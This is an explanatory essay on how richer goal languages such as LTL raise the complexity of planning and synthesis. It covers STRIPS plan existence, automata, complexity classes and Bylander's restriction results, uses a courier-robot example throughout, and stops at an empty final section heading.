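# How richer goal languages raise the cost of planning and synthesis

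## Planning tasks, goal languages and how difficulty is measured

Automated planning is the branch of computer science concerned with finding actions that achieve a goal, given a description of the world. Reactive synthesis, a closely related field in the study of hardware and software, uses algorithms to construct a controller that satisfies a specification whatever the environment does. Both fields build searchers, which are programs that take a goal and return behaviour, and researchers in both have spent decades measuring how much computation such a search needs in the worst case.

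The difficulty of planning depends heavily on which goals the searcher accepts. A program that accepts goals such as "never enter the office" or "keep coming back to the depot", as well as goals of reaching a given state, seems more general than one that accepts only the latter. It also seems closer to general-purpose search, which the researcher John Wentworth defines as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. To determine how much harder the extra goals make planning, we first need exact definitions of a world and a goal, and then a measure of difficulty that does not depend on any particular program.

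### The courier's world

For example, a courier robot might work in a building with three rooms: a depot, an office and a workshop. The depot opens directly into the office, and a door that can be open or closed separates the depot from the workshop. Two parcels start in the depot. A planning task describes this world with true-or-false variables. Twelve are enough here: three for the robot's position (one per room), one for the door, and four for each parcel, which can be in any of the three rooms or with the robot.

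Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can take it, and an effect, which changes the variables. Moving from the depot to the workshop has the precondition that the robot is in the depot and the door is open; the effect makes "robot in workshop" true and "robot in depot" false. The task also includes an initial state (robot and parcels in the depot, door closed) and a goal (parcel 1 in the workshop). One plan is to pick up parcel 1, open the door, move to the workshop and put the parcel down. Helmert and Röger (2025), in the University of Basel lecture slides *B7. Computational Complexity of Planning*, call the yes-or-no question of whether a task has a plan *plan existence*. Theorists like this version because it separates the difficulty of searching for a plan from the work of writing out a long one.

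A state assigns true or false to every variable, so n variables describe up to 2^n states, or 4,096 for the courier's twelve. Only 3 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 96 of these are physically possible, since most put the robot in two rooms at once or a parcel nowhere. Each additional parcel adds only four variables and six actions to the description but multiplies the number of possible states by four. With thirty parcels, the description has 124 variables and fewer than 200 actions, which would fit on a few pages, but the world has about 6.9 × 10^18 possible states.

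A planner can treat the states as points of a graph and the actions as arrows between them. Breadth-first search, which explores outward from the initial state and expands no point twice, then finds a plan in time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. This time is a low-degree polynomial in the number of states. But the planner's input is the description, and the number of states can be proportional to 2^n, where n is the number of variables. At a billion states per second, a search through the whole thirty-parcel building would take about 219 years. People sometimes disagree about whether planning is easy or hard because some measure size by the number of states and others by the length of the description. In the complexity results that follow, size means the length of the description.

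A huge state space makes it possible for a task to be hard but doesn't guarantee it. Delivering thirty parcels is easy, because the robot can take them one at a time, and no sensible program would enumerate the states first.

### Goals about a whole run

A condition on the final state can express many goals, but not all. "Never enter the office" applies to every moment of the robot's operation, and a courier that works indefinitely has no final state. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such goals because it describes infinite sequences of states, called infinite runs. Amir Pnueli introduced the use of temporal logic to specify reactive systems, which Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* describes as computer systems that continuously interact with their environment, such as circuits and communication protocols.

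An LTL formula combines the world's variables with "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators, and it is true or false at each step of a run. Writing φ and ψ for any two formulas:

- *next* φ holds at a step if φ holds at the following step;
- φ *until* ψ holds at a step if ψ holds then or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one;
- *eventually* φ holds at a step if φ holds then or at some later step;
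- *always* φ holds at a step if φ holds then and at every later step.

The last two are shorthand, since "eventually φ" means "true until φ" and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ". A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step.

The courier's delivery goal is *eventually* (parcel 1 in workshop), and its avoidance goal is *always not* (robot in office). Its return goal is *always eventually* (robot in depot), which requires infinitely many visits to the depot, because at every step of the run another visit is either happening or still to come. Swapping the operators gives a different goal, *eventually always* (robot in depot), which means that from some point on, the robot stays in the depot.

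The three goals differ in whether a finite part of the run can show that they have been met or have failed. The delivery goal is met permanently once the parcel reaches the workshop, and the avoidance goal fails permanently once the robot enters the office. No finite part of the run can show that the return goal has been met or has failed, because the robot may still come back after any absence and may stop coming back after any number of visits. A searcher that accepts the return goal therefore has to reason about infinite runs, even though the building has only 96 sensible states.

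Search algorithms usually handle such a goal with an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step. An automaton for the return goal needs two states, *home* and *away*. At each step it moves to *home* if the robot is in the depot and to *away* if not, and it accepts the run if it visits *home* infinitely often (the Büchi condition). For the avoidance goal, the two states are *clean* and *spoiled*. The automaton moves to *spoiled* at the first step in the office and stays there, and it accepts exactly the runs on which it never reaches *spoiled*. Both automata are deterministic, meaning that the current state and the current step of the run fix the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a run if some series of choices among them meets the acceptance condition. If the automaton is deterministic, a planner can pair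 every state of the world with every state of the automaton, which turns a goal about whole runs back into a question about a graph. For the courier and the return goal, that graph has 96 × 2 = 192 points, and the question is whether the robot can visit points whose automaton state is *home* infinitely often.

### Saying more and saying it shorter

Goal languages differ in expressiveness, meaning which goals they can express. For example, LTL can express the return goal, but a language of final-state conditions cannot. Goal languages also differ in succinctness, meaning how briefly they can express a goal, which is easy to confuse with expressiveness.

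Suppose the building has n rooms and the courier robot must visit each of them, in any order. The LTL formula joins n short pieces, "*eventually* (robot in room 1)" and so on, with "and". An automaton for the same goal must track which rooms the robot has visited. It needs a separate state for each of the 2^n possible sets of rooms, because merging the states for any two sets would make it accept a run that misses a room or reject one that visits them all. For twenty rooms, the formula is a few lines long and the automaton has 1,048,576 states.

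Monadic second-order logic, in which a formula can quantify over steps of the run and over sets of steps, is a far more extreme case. Büchi proved that this logic can state exactly the same goals as automata over infinite runs. But Finkbeiner recounts that the translation from formula to automaton is nonelementary in the length of the formula, meaning that no tower of exponentials of any fixed height (2 to the 2 to the 2, and so on) bounds the growth. A searcher that takes its goals as formulas has a far worse worst case than one that takes them as automata, even though both accept the same goals, because the formulas can be so much shorter. A high complexity figure can thus reflect how briefly a language states goals rather than how many different goals it can state.

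### Complexity classes and what is proved about them

The worst-case complexity of an algorithm describes how its use of time or memory grows with the length of the input, measured at each length on the input where the algorithm does worst. If a description as long as that of the thirty-parcel building encodes a much harder puzzle, the worst case for that length depends on the puzzle and not on the building. A complexity class is the set of all problems that some algorithm can solve within a given limit. The class P, for instance, contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, and theorists commonly use it as a stand-in for "tractable".

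A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. Four classes beyond P matter most for planning and synthesis.

| Class | Limit on an input of length n | Is there a proof that its complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm? |
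|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | memory polynomial in n | No; this rests on P ≠ PSPACE |
| EXPTIME | time 2^p(n), with p a polynomial | Yes |
| EXPSPACE | memory 2^p(n) | Yes |
| 2EXPTIME | time 2^(2^p(n)) | Yes, and no exponential-time algorithm either |

Each class contains the ones above it. A program can use only as much new memory at each step as a fixed limit allows, so a program that runs in exponential time needs at most exponential memory. A program with m bits of memory has roughly 2^m configurations, just as n variables give 2^n states. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever, so a program that uses polynomial memory and halts takes at most exponential time. Doubly exponential growth is much faster than exponential growth. For n = 10, 2^n is 1,024, while 2^(2^n) has 309 digits.

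The time hierarchy theorem establishes that more time allows programs to solve strictly more problems, which containment alone does not show. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) traces the theorem back to Hartmanis and Stearns. The proof uses diagonalization. For a fixed time limit, let D be a program that takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text up to the limit, and gives the opposite answer. D needs somewhat more time than the limit. No program that always finishes within the limit can give the same answers as D, because D gives the opposite answer on that program's text.

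With an exponential limit, this argument yields problems in 2EXPTIME that lie outside EXPTIME. An exponential-time algorithm for one 2EXPTIME-hard problem would, through the translations, solve every problem in 2EXPTIME in exponential time, contradicting the theorem. So no 2EXPTIME-hard problem can be solved in exponential time, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. The corresponding theorem for memory separates PSPACE from EXPSPACE. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) uses it to show that a problem lies outside PSPACE with no further assumption.

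The hierarchy theorems don't show that PSPACE-complete problems are intractable, because they compare time with time and memory with memory, while separating P from PSPACE means comparing time with memory. Calling a PSPACE-complete problem intractable therefore assumes that P and PSPACE differ. One such problem is to decide, given a list of deterministic automata, whether any input is accepted by all of them. For the courier, this means deciding whether any run meets every goal on a list. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, but the unconditional bound that *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* credits to Wehar excludes only running times a little below L², where L is the length of the input. Proving the problem intractable would require excluding every polynomial running time.

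Whether EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE is just as uncertain. In *Open No More*, an October 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the difference between PSPACE and NEXP as something that theorists believe. NEXP contains EXPTIME, so a proof that PSPACE differs from EXPTIME would also have proved that PSPACE differs from NEXP. An EXPTIME-complete planning problem is certainly outside P, but it is still only conjectured to be harder than a PSPACE-complete one.

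Unlike a proved lower bound, one that rests on an unproved conjecture can lose its support. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds relied on the conjecture, and they recover many of them in slightly weaker form from an older hypothesis. The claim that PSPACE-complete planning is intractable also rests on an unproved assumption, and a proof that P = PSPACE would make that claim false.

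A proof that P = PSPACE looks very unlikely, and as of early December 2026 the equality appears to have been neither proved nor disproved. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow described P versus NP as unsolved and without any good approach. NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, lies between P and PSPACE, so a proof that P = PSPACE would also have shown that P = NP. A proof that P ≠ PSPACE could in principle come before P versus NP is settled. For that reason Wenner (2009), in *P vs. PSPACE*, recommended the question as an easier one to attack, and offered a €100 prize. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that even the November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why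 Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), from the same month, still qualifies a hardness result with "unless P = PSPACE".

Specialists disagree about how long this will last. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, from people or machines. In the week of the VP ≠ VNP proof, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would also make the intractability of PSPACE-complete problems unconditional, since any problem in NP but outside P is also in PSPACE.

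Even an unconditional bound only describes how the time or memory needed grows with input size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's 3SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store. A theoretical speed-up can therefore be worthless in practice. Theoretical hardness can also be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that existing tools solve or approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems well. Worst-case hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every input, but algorithms can still do well on many of the tasks that arise in practice.

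### Where the cost comes from

When the input contains both a world and a goal, a single complexity figure doesn't show how much each contributes to the computation required. Domain complexity measures how that computation grows with the description of the world when the goal is fixed, and goal complexity measures how it grows with the goal when the world is fixed. The size of the graph of pairs is the number of world states times the number of automaton states. If the courier keeps the return goal but moves to ever larger buildings, the automaton stays at two states while the number of world states may grow as 2^n. If the courier stays in the three-room building and the goal gains more clauses, the world stays at 96 states, and the graph's growth depends only on how fast the automaton grows with the formula.

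Measuring difficulty separately for goal size and world size matters in practice, because people tend to write short goals about large worlds. A task may still be manageable if its difficulty grows very quickly with the goal but slowly with the world. The reverse would be much worse, and a single measure based on the combined size cannot distinguish the two cases.

Plan existence for reaching a state is PSPACE-complete, and synthesis from LTL specifications is 2EXPTIME-complete. This gap also can't be attributed to LTL alone, because the environment changes along with the goal language. In the planning problem, every action has one known outcome and only the courier acts. In the synthesis problem, the environment acts too, as though a stranger could open and shut the workshop door at will. The courier then needs a strategy, a rule that chooses the next action from what it has observed so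 far, and the strategy must work whatever the stranger does.

The environment alone might account for the whole gap. Helmert and Röger list results for planning tasks whose goals are only conditions on a state to reach. If actions have several possible outcomes and the robot can see which one occurred, plan existence is EXPTIME-complete. If the robot sees only part of the state, plan existence is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same class as LTL synthesis.

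The measured complexity of a planning task also depends on the notation used to describe it. The thirty-parcel building needs ninety separate pick-up actions, one for each parcel in each room, but a single template with blanks for the parcel and the room could replace them all. According to Helmert and Röger, such templates usually add one exponential level to the complexity of plan existence, and they take the predictable case from PSPACE-complete to EXPSPACE-complete. The building, the parcels and the plans that work remain the same, but complexity is measured relative to the length of the description, so the same search counts as harder when the description is shorter. Isolating the difficulty added by a richer goal language therefore requires changing the goals while keeping the world and the notation fixed, and the goals must also stay fixed when measuring the effect of an uncertain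 or hostile world.

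## Reaching a state that satisfies a condition

In the simplest goal language, which is the baseline for judging richer ones, a goal is a list of facts about the final state, such as "parcel 1 in the workshop, door closed". Theorists usually study this language in propositional STRIPS, a simplified version of the notation introduced in 1971 with the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Preconditions, effects and goals are all lists of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. An action sets the variables listed in its effect and leaves the rest unchanged. A goal need not mention every variable. For example, "parcel 1 in workshop, not door open" fixes two of the courier's twelve variables, and any state with those two values satisfies it. The planner knows the initial state, and each action has exactly one outcome.

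*Complexity Results for Planning* (Bylander, 1991) showed that deciding whether these tasks have a plan is PSPACE-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gave full proofs and analyzed many special cases. The proof shows that the problem is in PSPACE and that it is PSPACE-hard.

### A short description with a very long plan

Plan existence can be decided by guessing a whole plan and checking it by simulation. Some solvable tasks have no plan of polynomial length, so this method does not show that plan existence is in NP.

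Jonsson and Bäckström, in *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation*, describe one that works like a binary counter. It has n variables, p1 to pn, all false at the start, and the goal is to make pn true and all the others false. Flipping p1 has no precondition. Flipping any later variable requires the variable just before it to be true and all the earlier ones to be false. With three variables, and 1 for true, the only direct route is

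000 → 100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 111 → 101 → 001,

which takes seven actions and visits all eight states. There is no shortcut, because at most two actions apply in any state: flipping p1, and flipping the variable just after the first true one. After the first step, one of these always undoes the previous action, so a plan that never doubles back has no choices to make.

Before pn can flip, p(n−1) must be the only true variable among those before it, which requires solving the counter with n − 1 variables. After the flip, p(n−1) must become false again, which means undoing those steps in reverse order. The length of the shortest plan, L(n), is therefore 2L(n−1) + 1, with L(1) = 1, so L(n) = 2^n − 1. Ten variables need 1,023 actions, and thirty need 1,073,741,823, even though the description of the thirty-variable problem has only sixty actions, two per variable.

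A program with polynomial memory can't store such a plan, so it can't guess the whole plan at once. This doesn't prove that plan existence lies outside NP, since a short proof that a plan exists might take some other form.

### Why polynomial memory is enough

The program can still guess the plan one action at a time and forget each action once it has simulated it. It keeps only the current state and a count of the steps so far:

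1. If the current state satisfies the goal, answer yes.
2. If the count has reached 2^n − 1, give up.
3. Otherwise guess an applicable action, replace the current state with the resulting one, add one to the count and return to step 1.

The limit in step 2 never makes the program miss a solvable problem. A plan that visits the same state twice contains a loop, and cutting out all the loops leaves a plan that visits each of the 2^n states at most once. The state and the count take n bits each, so whenever a plan exists, some series of guesses finds one in polynomial memory. By Savitch's theorem, any problem that a guessing program can solve in polynomial memory can also be solved in polynomial memory by an ordinary program, without guessing.

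Bylander also gives a version without guesses, which shows how the theorem works. To check whether state t is reachable from state s in at most N steps, the program tries every state m as a midpoint. For each one, it checks whether m is reachable from s in half the steps, and then whether t is reachable from m in the other half. When N is down to 1, it checks whether s and t are equal or a single action connects them. Halving 2^n reaches 1 after n rounds, so the program never has more than about n unfinished checks at once, and it stores three states for each. For the thirty-variable counter, that comes to about 2,700 bits plus some bookkeeping, which is less than a kilobyte.

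Saving memory this way takes an enormous amount of time. With n variables, each question can lead to 2 × 2^n smaller ones, so a problem with thirty variables may need up to 2^930 basic checks. Breadth-first search would visit at most 2^30 states, but it would have to store them.

### Why planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE

The other half of the proof turns an arbitrary computation with limited memory into a planning task. The standard model of such a computation is a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of control states. For example, a rule might make the machine write b, move right and switch to control state r whenever it reads symbol a in control state q. For any problem in PSPACE, some Turing machine solves it using a number of cells polynomial in the input length.

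Helmert and Röger describe the machine's situation with one variable for each control state, one for each head position, and one for each pair of a cell and a symbol. Each rule becomes one action per cell. The action for the rule above at cell 7 requires control state q, the head at cell 7 and symbol a in cell 7. It writes b in cell 7, moves the head to cell 8 and changes the control state to r. The initial state describes the machine with its input on the tape, and the goal is the single variable for the accepting control state.

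A plan for this task records, step by step, how the machine accepts its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. The translation is also compact, turning a machine with ten control states, three symbols and a hundred cells into a task with 410 variables and at most 3,000 actions. Deciding whether a plan exists is therefore PSPACE-hard.

The machine's rules determine its next step, so at most one action applies in each state and the planner never has to choose. The task is hard only because the computation from the initial state to the answer may be long. The goal stays the same whatever problem the machine solves, so domain complexity is PSPACE-complete even for a goal that only requires one variable to be true. Goal complexity is low by comparison, because in a fixed world a planner can list the reachable states once and test any new goal against each of them. For the courier,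 this takes at most 96 tests per goal.

### Which restrictions on actions help

Bylander then asked how much the actions must be restricted before planning becomes easier. In the table, a positive precondition requires a variable to be true, and a positive effect makes a variable true.

| Restriction on the task | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
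| One effect, any number of preconditions | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition, any number of effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Positive effects only | NP-complete |
| One precondition and one positive effect | NP-complete |
| Positive preconditions only, and one effect | Polynomial |
| No preconditions | Polynomial |
| One precondition, and at most g goal conditions for a fixed g | Polynomial |

The restrictions in the first group leave enough room to simulate a Turing machine. For example, Bylander gets down to two preconditions and two effects by splitting each machine step into three smaller actions. (He had earlier classified the case of one precondition as NP-complete, and the 1994 paper corrects this.)

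If all effects are positive, a variable that becomes true stays true. Every useful action makes at least one new variable true, so a plan needs no more actions than there are variables, and a program can guess the whole plan at once. Planning is still difficult because making one variable true may block an action that needs it to be false. Bylander uses this to encode 3SAT, the problem of choosing truth values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. For each logical variable, one action chooses "true" and requires that "false" has not been chosen, and a second does the opposite. Further actions mark the clauses that each choice satisfies, and the goal is to mark every clause.

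With positive preconditions and a single effect per action, making a variable true never prevents a later action. A planner can therefore make variables true first and false afterwards, as long as it avoids making true any variable it can't make false again. Bylander uses this to explain why it is easy to find some plan, though not necessarily a shortest one, for rearranging stacks of blocks. The planner can put every block on the table, then build the new stacks from the bottom up. Planning without preconditions is also easy, because the planner can work backwards. It picks as the last action one that spoils none of the goal conditions, crosses off the conditions that action achieves, and repeats.

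These restrictions are severe. The courier example violates the two that concern only actions, because picking up a parcel has preconditions and changes two variables, yet planning deliveries is easy. Bylander thought that restricting a general-purpose planner enough to guarantee polynomial time would destroy its generality.

Another approach restricts how the variables depend on one another. The causal graph of a task has an arrow from variable u to variable v if some action that changes v also requires a value of u or changes u. In the counter, all arrows run from earlier variables to later ones, so the graph has no cycles. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw (2013), in *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning*, proved that plan existence remains PSPACE-complete for acyclic graphs, which many researchers had expected to make planning easier. The proof interlocks counters into nested loops,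 so that a plan has to run through every combination of values for a set of logical variables. LAMA 2011, the best planner they tried, solved these loops only up to four logical variables, and its plan for four had 200 actions.

Stronger conditions on the graph do help. In *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*, Brafman and Domshlak (2003) found a polynomial algorithm for graphs that have no cycles even when arrow directions are ignored, provided that the number of arrows into each variable has a fixed limit. Giménez and Jonsson (2008) later showed in *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs* that the problem is NP-complete without that limit.

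Whether a class of tasks is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete may matter less for running time than it seems to. In *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson showed that for most natural classes of either kind, a planner needs only slightly more than 2^n time for tasks with n true-or-false variables. They also proved nearly matching lower bounds, but these assume a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis has been refuted, as Brunner and colleagues discuss in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, so the lower bounds have lost their support.

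### Shorter goals and richer goals

Only the last row of the table restricts the goal. If every action has at most one precondition, plan existence is PSPACE-complete for goals of any length but polynomial for goals with at most g conditions.

The algorithm searches backwards from the goal. Suppose the goal is A and B, and the last action makes A true and requires C. Then B and C must hold just before that action. Each step back removes at least one condition and adds at most one, so the list never exceeds g conditions. With 100 variables and g = 3, there are about 1.3 million possible lists of three literals, compared with 2^100 states. The time grows roughly as n^(2g), which is polynomial only because g is fixed.

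This no longer holds if actions can have two preconditions. An action that requires both C and D turns two conditions into three, and the list can keep growing. More generally, a planning task can get around a limit on the number of goal conditions by including an extra action whose preconditions are all the original goal conditions and whose only effect is to make a new variable, "done", true. The new goal is the single condition "done", and the task is as hard as before.

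Bylander reports one more case in which shorter goals help. If actions have only positive preconditions and can only make variables false, plan existence is NP-complete in general but polynomial for a fixed number g of goal conditions. The trick fails here because no action can make "done" true. A false variable can never become true again, so the only useful actions are those that directly achieve a goal condition. A plan needs at most g of them, and a planner can try every sequence up to that length.

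A goal can also be a propositional formula, which combines variables freely with "and", "or" and "not". Such a formula can express "exactly one of the two parcels is in the workshop", which a list of literals can't. Plan existence with formula goals is still PSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as before because a list of literals is itself a formula. It stays in PSPACE because the step-by-step search only tests the goal on one complete state at a time, and this test is quick for a formula. Helmert and Röger state their membership proof directly for formula goals. The argument doesn't carry over unchanged to temporal goals, which depend on the whole run.

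In worlds that are otherwise easy, a formula goal can be harder to plan for than a list of literals. Suppose every variable starts false and has one action, without preconditions, that makes it true. Deciding whether a plan exists is then trivial if the goal is a list of literals. If the goal is a formula, a plan exists exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies it, so the problem becomes Boolean satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. In the general case, planning is already hard enough that this difference doesn't show.

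Limiting the plan's length has a similar effect. Asking for a plan of at most k actions leaves the general problem PSPACE-complete. But Bylander showed that when actions have no preconditions, the limit takes the problem from polynomial to NP-complete. The contrast is even greater in one class that Jonsson and colleagues studied, where the causal graph is acyclic and every variable can change from any value to any other. Every task in that class has a plan, yet deciding whether it has one of at most k actions is PSPACE-complete.

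### One precondition and one effect

Bylander could show only that planning is NP-hard and in PSPACE when actions have one effect and a fixed number of preconditions. He speculated that these cases would fall at regular points in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes between NP and PSPACE. Jonsson and colleagues disproved this by showing that two preconditions are enough for PSPACE-completeness.

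The complexity of planning when each action has one precondition and one effect is still open. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) tried to determine how long the shortest plans can get. If their length is always polynomial, then plan existence is NP-complete. They considered only goals that fix every variable. Any difficulty must come from long goals, since Bylander's backward search handles short ones in polynomial time.

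They wrote the search for the worst possible task, the one whose shortest plan is longest, as a logic problem and gave it to a solver. With five variables, the worst task needs 29 actions, while a plan through all 32 states would have 31. With six variables, it needs 39 out of a possible 63, and the computation took about two weeks on one processor core. With seven variables, they found a task that needs 50 actions out of a possible 127, but could not rule out one that needs more. In the families of tasks they tabulate for more variables, plan length also grows slowly, reaching at most 176 actions for sixteen variables.

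These figures suggest polynomial growth, but seven variables are too few to tell much about the long run, and the larger families might not be the worst cases. Edelkamp and colleagues proved a far weaker general bound. For sixteen or more variables, and under a mild condition on the actions, a shortest plan leaves at least a quarter of the states unvisited, which still allows exponential length. They also printed an attempted proof by the language model DeepSeek v3.2 that plans never need more than about n³ actions, but rejected it because one step fails on an example with four variables.

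Finding a family of tasks whose shortest plans are exponentially long would not settle the question either. The plan itself could not then serve as a short proof, but some other short proof might exist.

### Knowing that a plan exists without writing it out

The binary counter needs a very long plan, but it is easy to prove that one exists. Jonsson and Bäckström define a class of tasks, called 3S, that includes the counter and for which deciding whether a plan exists takes only polynomial time. Their algorithm starts with a variable that depends on no other, which in the counter is p1. Since p1 can flip at any time, it can always take whatever value a later action needs, so it can't prevent a plan from existing. The algorithm deletes p1, after which p2 can flip freely, and continues in the same way. After n deletions no variables are left, and the algorithm reports that a plan exists.

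The plan contains 2^n − 1 actions, so writing it out still takes that many steps. No algorithm can generate plans for this class in polynomial time, whether or not P equals PSPACE. Jonsson and Bäckström's planner runs in time polynomial in the combined size of the task and the plan, and it can often output the first actions before computing the rest. But the plan it finds may be much longer than necessary.

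They doubt that exponentially long plans matter much in applications, since the only natural examples they know of are puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. Even when a plan is that long, a planner may not have to write it down. In the counter, it can follow a rule that depends only on the current state. The rule flips p1 if the number of true variables is even, and otherwise flips the variable just after the first true one. For thirty variables, this rule replaces a list of more than a billion actions.

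## Goals about the whole course of a plan in a predictable world

A goal such as "visit the office, and have parcel 1 in the workshop exactly three actions later" concerns the timing of events, so it can be expressed in LTL but not as a list of facts about the final state. When every action has a single known outcome, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for arbitrary LTL goals, as it is for reaching a state. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, report the same result for LTLf, a version of LTL in which formulas are interpreted over finite runs. In LTLf, *next* φ is false at the last step of a run because no step follows it.

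Planning for these goals is at least as hard as planning to reach a state, since reaching a state is the special case "*eventually* (these facts hold)". The proof that it is no harder uses an automaton.

### From a formula to a set of things still due

In LTL, the office goal is *eventually* (robot in office and *next next next* parcel 1 in workshop). "*Eventually* φ" holds at a step if φ holds there, or if "*eventually* φ" holds at the following step. At each step, an automaton that reads the run can therefore postpone the whole goal to the next step or, if the robot is in the office, commit to this visit and check three steps later whether parcel 1 is in the workshop.

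The automaton's state is the set of formulas still to be satisfied. For this goal there are five such sets: the whole goal, the parcel in the workshop in three steps, in two steps, in one step, and nothing. The automaton is nondeterministic because it can choose between postponing and committing. A deterministic automaton cannot choose, so it must track which of the last three steps were in the office, since any of them might be the visit that counts. That takes 2^3 states, plus one for a goal already met. If the gap is twenty steps instead of three, the nondeterministic automaton has 22 states and the deterministic one has 1,048,577.

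*Until* unfolds similarly. The formula φ *until* ψ holds if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ *until* ψ holds at the next step. Unfolding a formula produces only pieces of that formula, so a formula with m subformulas needs at most about 2^m sets. A deterministic automaton for an LTLf formula can be exponentially larger again.

### Searching the world and the automaton together

The planner can now pair the building with this automaton, as with the return goal, and look for a path through the 96 × 5 = 480 pairs. Each step along the path combines an action with a choice of the automaton's next state. A shortest plan for the office goal takes six actions:

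| Step | Action just taken | Still due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The whole goal |
| 1 | Pick up parcel 1 | The whole goal |
| 2 | Open the door | The whole goal |
| 3 | Move to the office | Parcel 1 in workshop in three steps |
| 4 | Move to the depot | Parcel 1 in workshop in two steps |
| 5 | Move to the workshop | Parcel 1 in workshop in one step |
| 6 | Put down parcel 1 | Nothing |

At step 3 the planner commits to this office visit, although nothing so far shows that the parcel will arrive on time. It can guess this because it also chooses the later actions. A bad guess leads to a dead end in the search, and any path that ends with nothing due is a correct plan. If a stranger could shut the door after step 3, no such guess would be safe, so planning against an adversary requires deterministic automata.

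For a long formula, even the nondeterministic automaton may be too large to store. The planner can instead work on the fly, computing each pair only when the search reaches it. One set of due formulas takes m bits, one for each subformula, and the unfolding rules determine which sets can come next. The step-by-step guessing program for reachability must now also store these m bits, guess an automaton choice along with each action, and give up after about 2^(n+m) steps instead of 2^n. Its memory use is still polynomial, so Savitch's theorem still applies.

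With thirty variables and twenty subformulas, Bylander's midpoint method would need about 7,500 bits plus bookkeeping, which is still less than a kilobyte. The same method could need far more memory on a deterministic automaton, which may have up to 2^(2^m) states for a formula with m subformulas. With twenty subformulas, recording the automaton's current state could take 2^20 bits, or more than a million.

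### Plans that never end

Suppose the courier must keep returning to both the depot and the workshop forever. Any plan that achieves this is infinitely long, but it can have a finite description, such as opening the door once and then alternating forever between moving to the workshop and moving back to the depot.

Every achievable LTL goal in a predictable world has a plan of this shape, a path followed by a loop. The Büchi condition requires infinitely many visits to accepting states, so that an accepted run can't postpone an "eventually" forever. The graph of pairs is finite, so an accepted run must visit at least one accepting pair infinitely often. The planner can follow the run to this pair, then forever repeat the part of the run between two visits to it. If the planner cuts out detours, neither part needs more actions than there are pairs.

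To find such a plan, the guessing program guesses steps until it reaches an accepting pair. It stores a copy of that pair and continues until it reaches the pair again. The copy adds only n + m bits, so planning for infinite runs is also in PSPACE.

De Giacomo and Vardi applied automata over infinite runs to planning in 1999. De Giacomo and colleagues group that work with planning by model checking. A model checker tests whether every run of a system satisfies a formula and, if not, returns a run that violates it. Given the courier's world and the claim that no run meets the goal, the checker either confirms the claim or returns a run that meets the goal, which is a plan.

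### The goal's share of the cost

PSPACE-completeness describes complexity in terms of the combined size of the world and the goal, so it doesn't show how complexity grows with the goal alone. When the world is fixed, that growth is low if the goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end, but planning for temporal goals can still be PSPACE-hard.

The workshop door shows why. While in the depot, the courier can open or close the door, or leave it as it is by picking up or putting down a parcel. With 1 for open and 0 for closed, the door's positions over time can form any string of bits after the initial 0. A formula can require this string to list, in consecutive blocks, the successive configurations of a Turing machine with limited memory. It compares each cell with its neighbourhood in the previous block by using *next* as many times as a block is long. The formula has polynomial length,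 and the courier has a plan exactly when the machine accepts its input. The goal encodes the machine here, whereas the actions encoded it in the earlier hardness proof for reaching a state.

De Giacomo and colleagues write that in deterministic worlds, the added expressiveness requires more sophisticated algorithms but does not raise worst-case complexity. This is true when complexity is measured in the size of the world and the goal together. When only the goal grows, complexity rises from polynomial to PSPACE-complete. When only the world grows, the goal's automaton multiplies the number of states to search by a constant, though a constant of several thousand may still be too much for a planner in practice.

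### Rewriting the goal during the search

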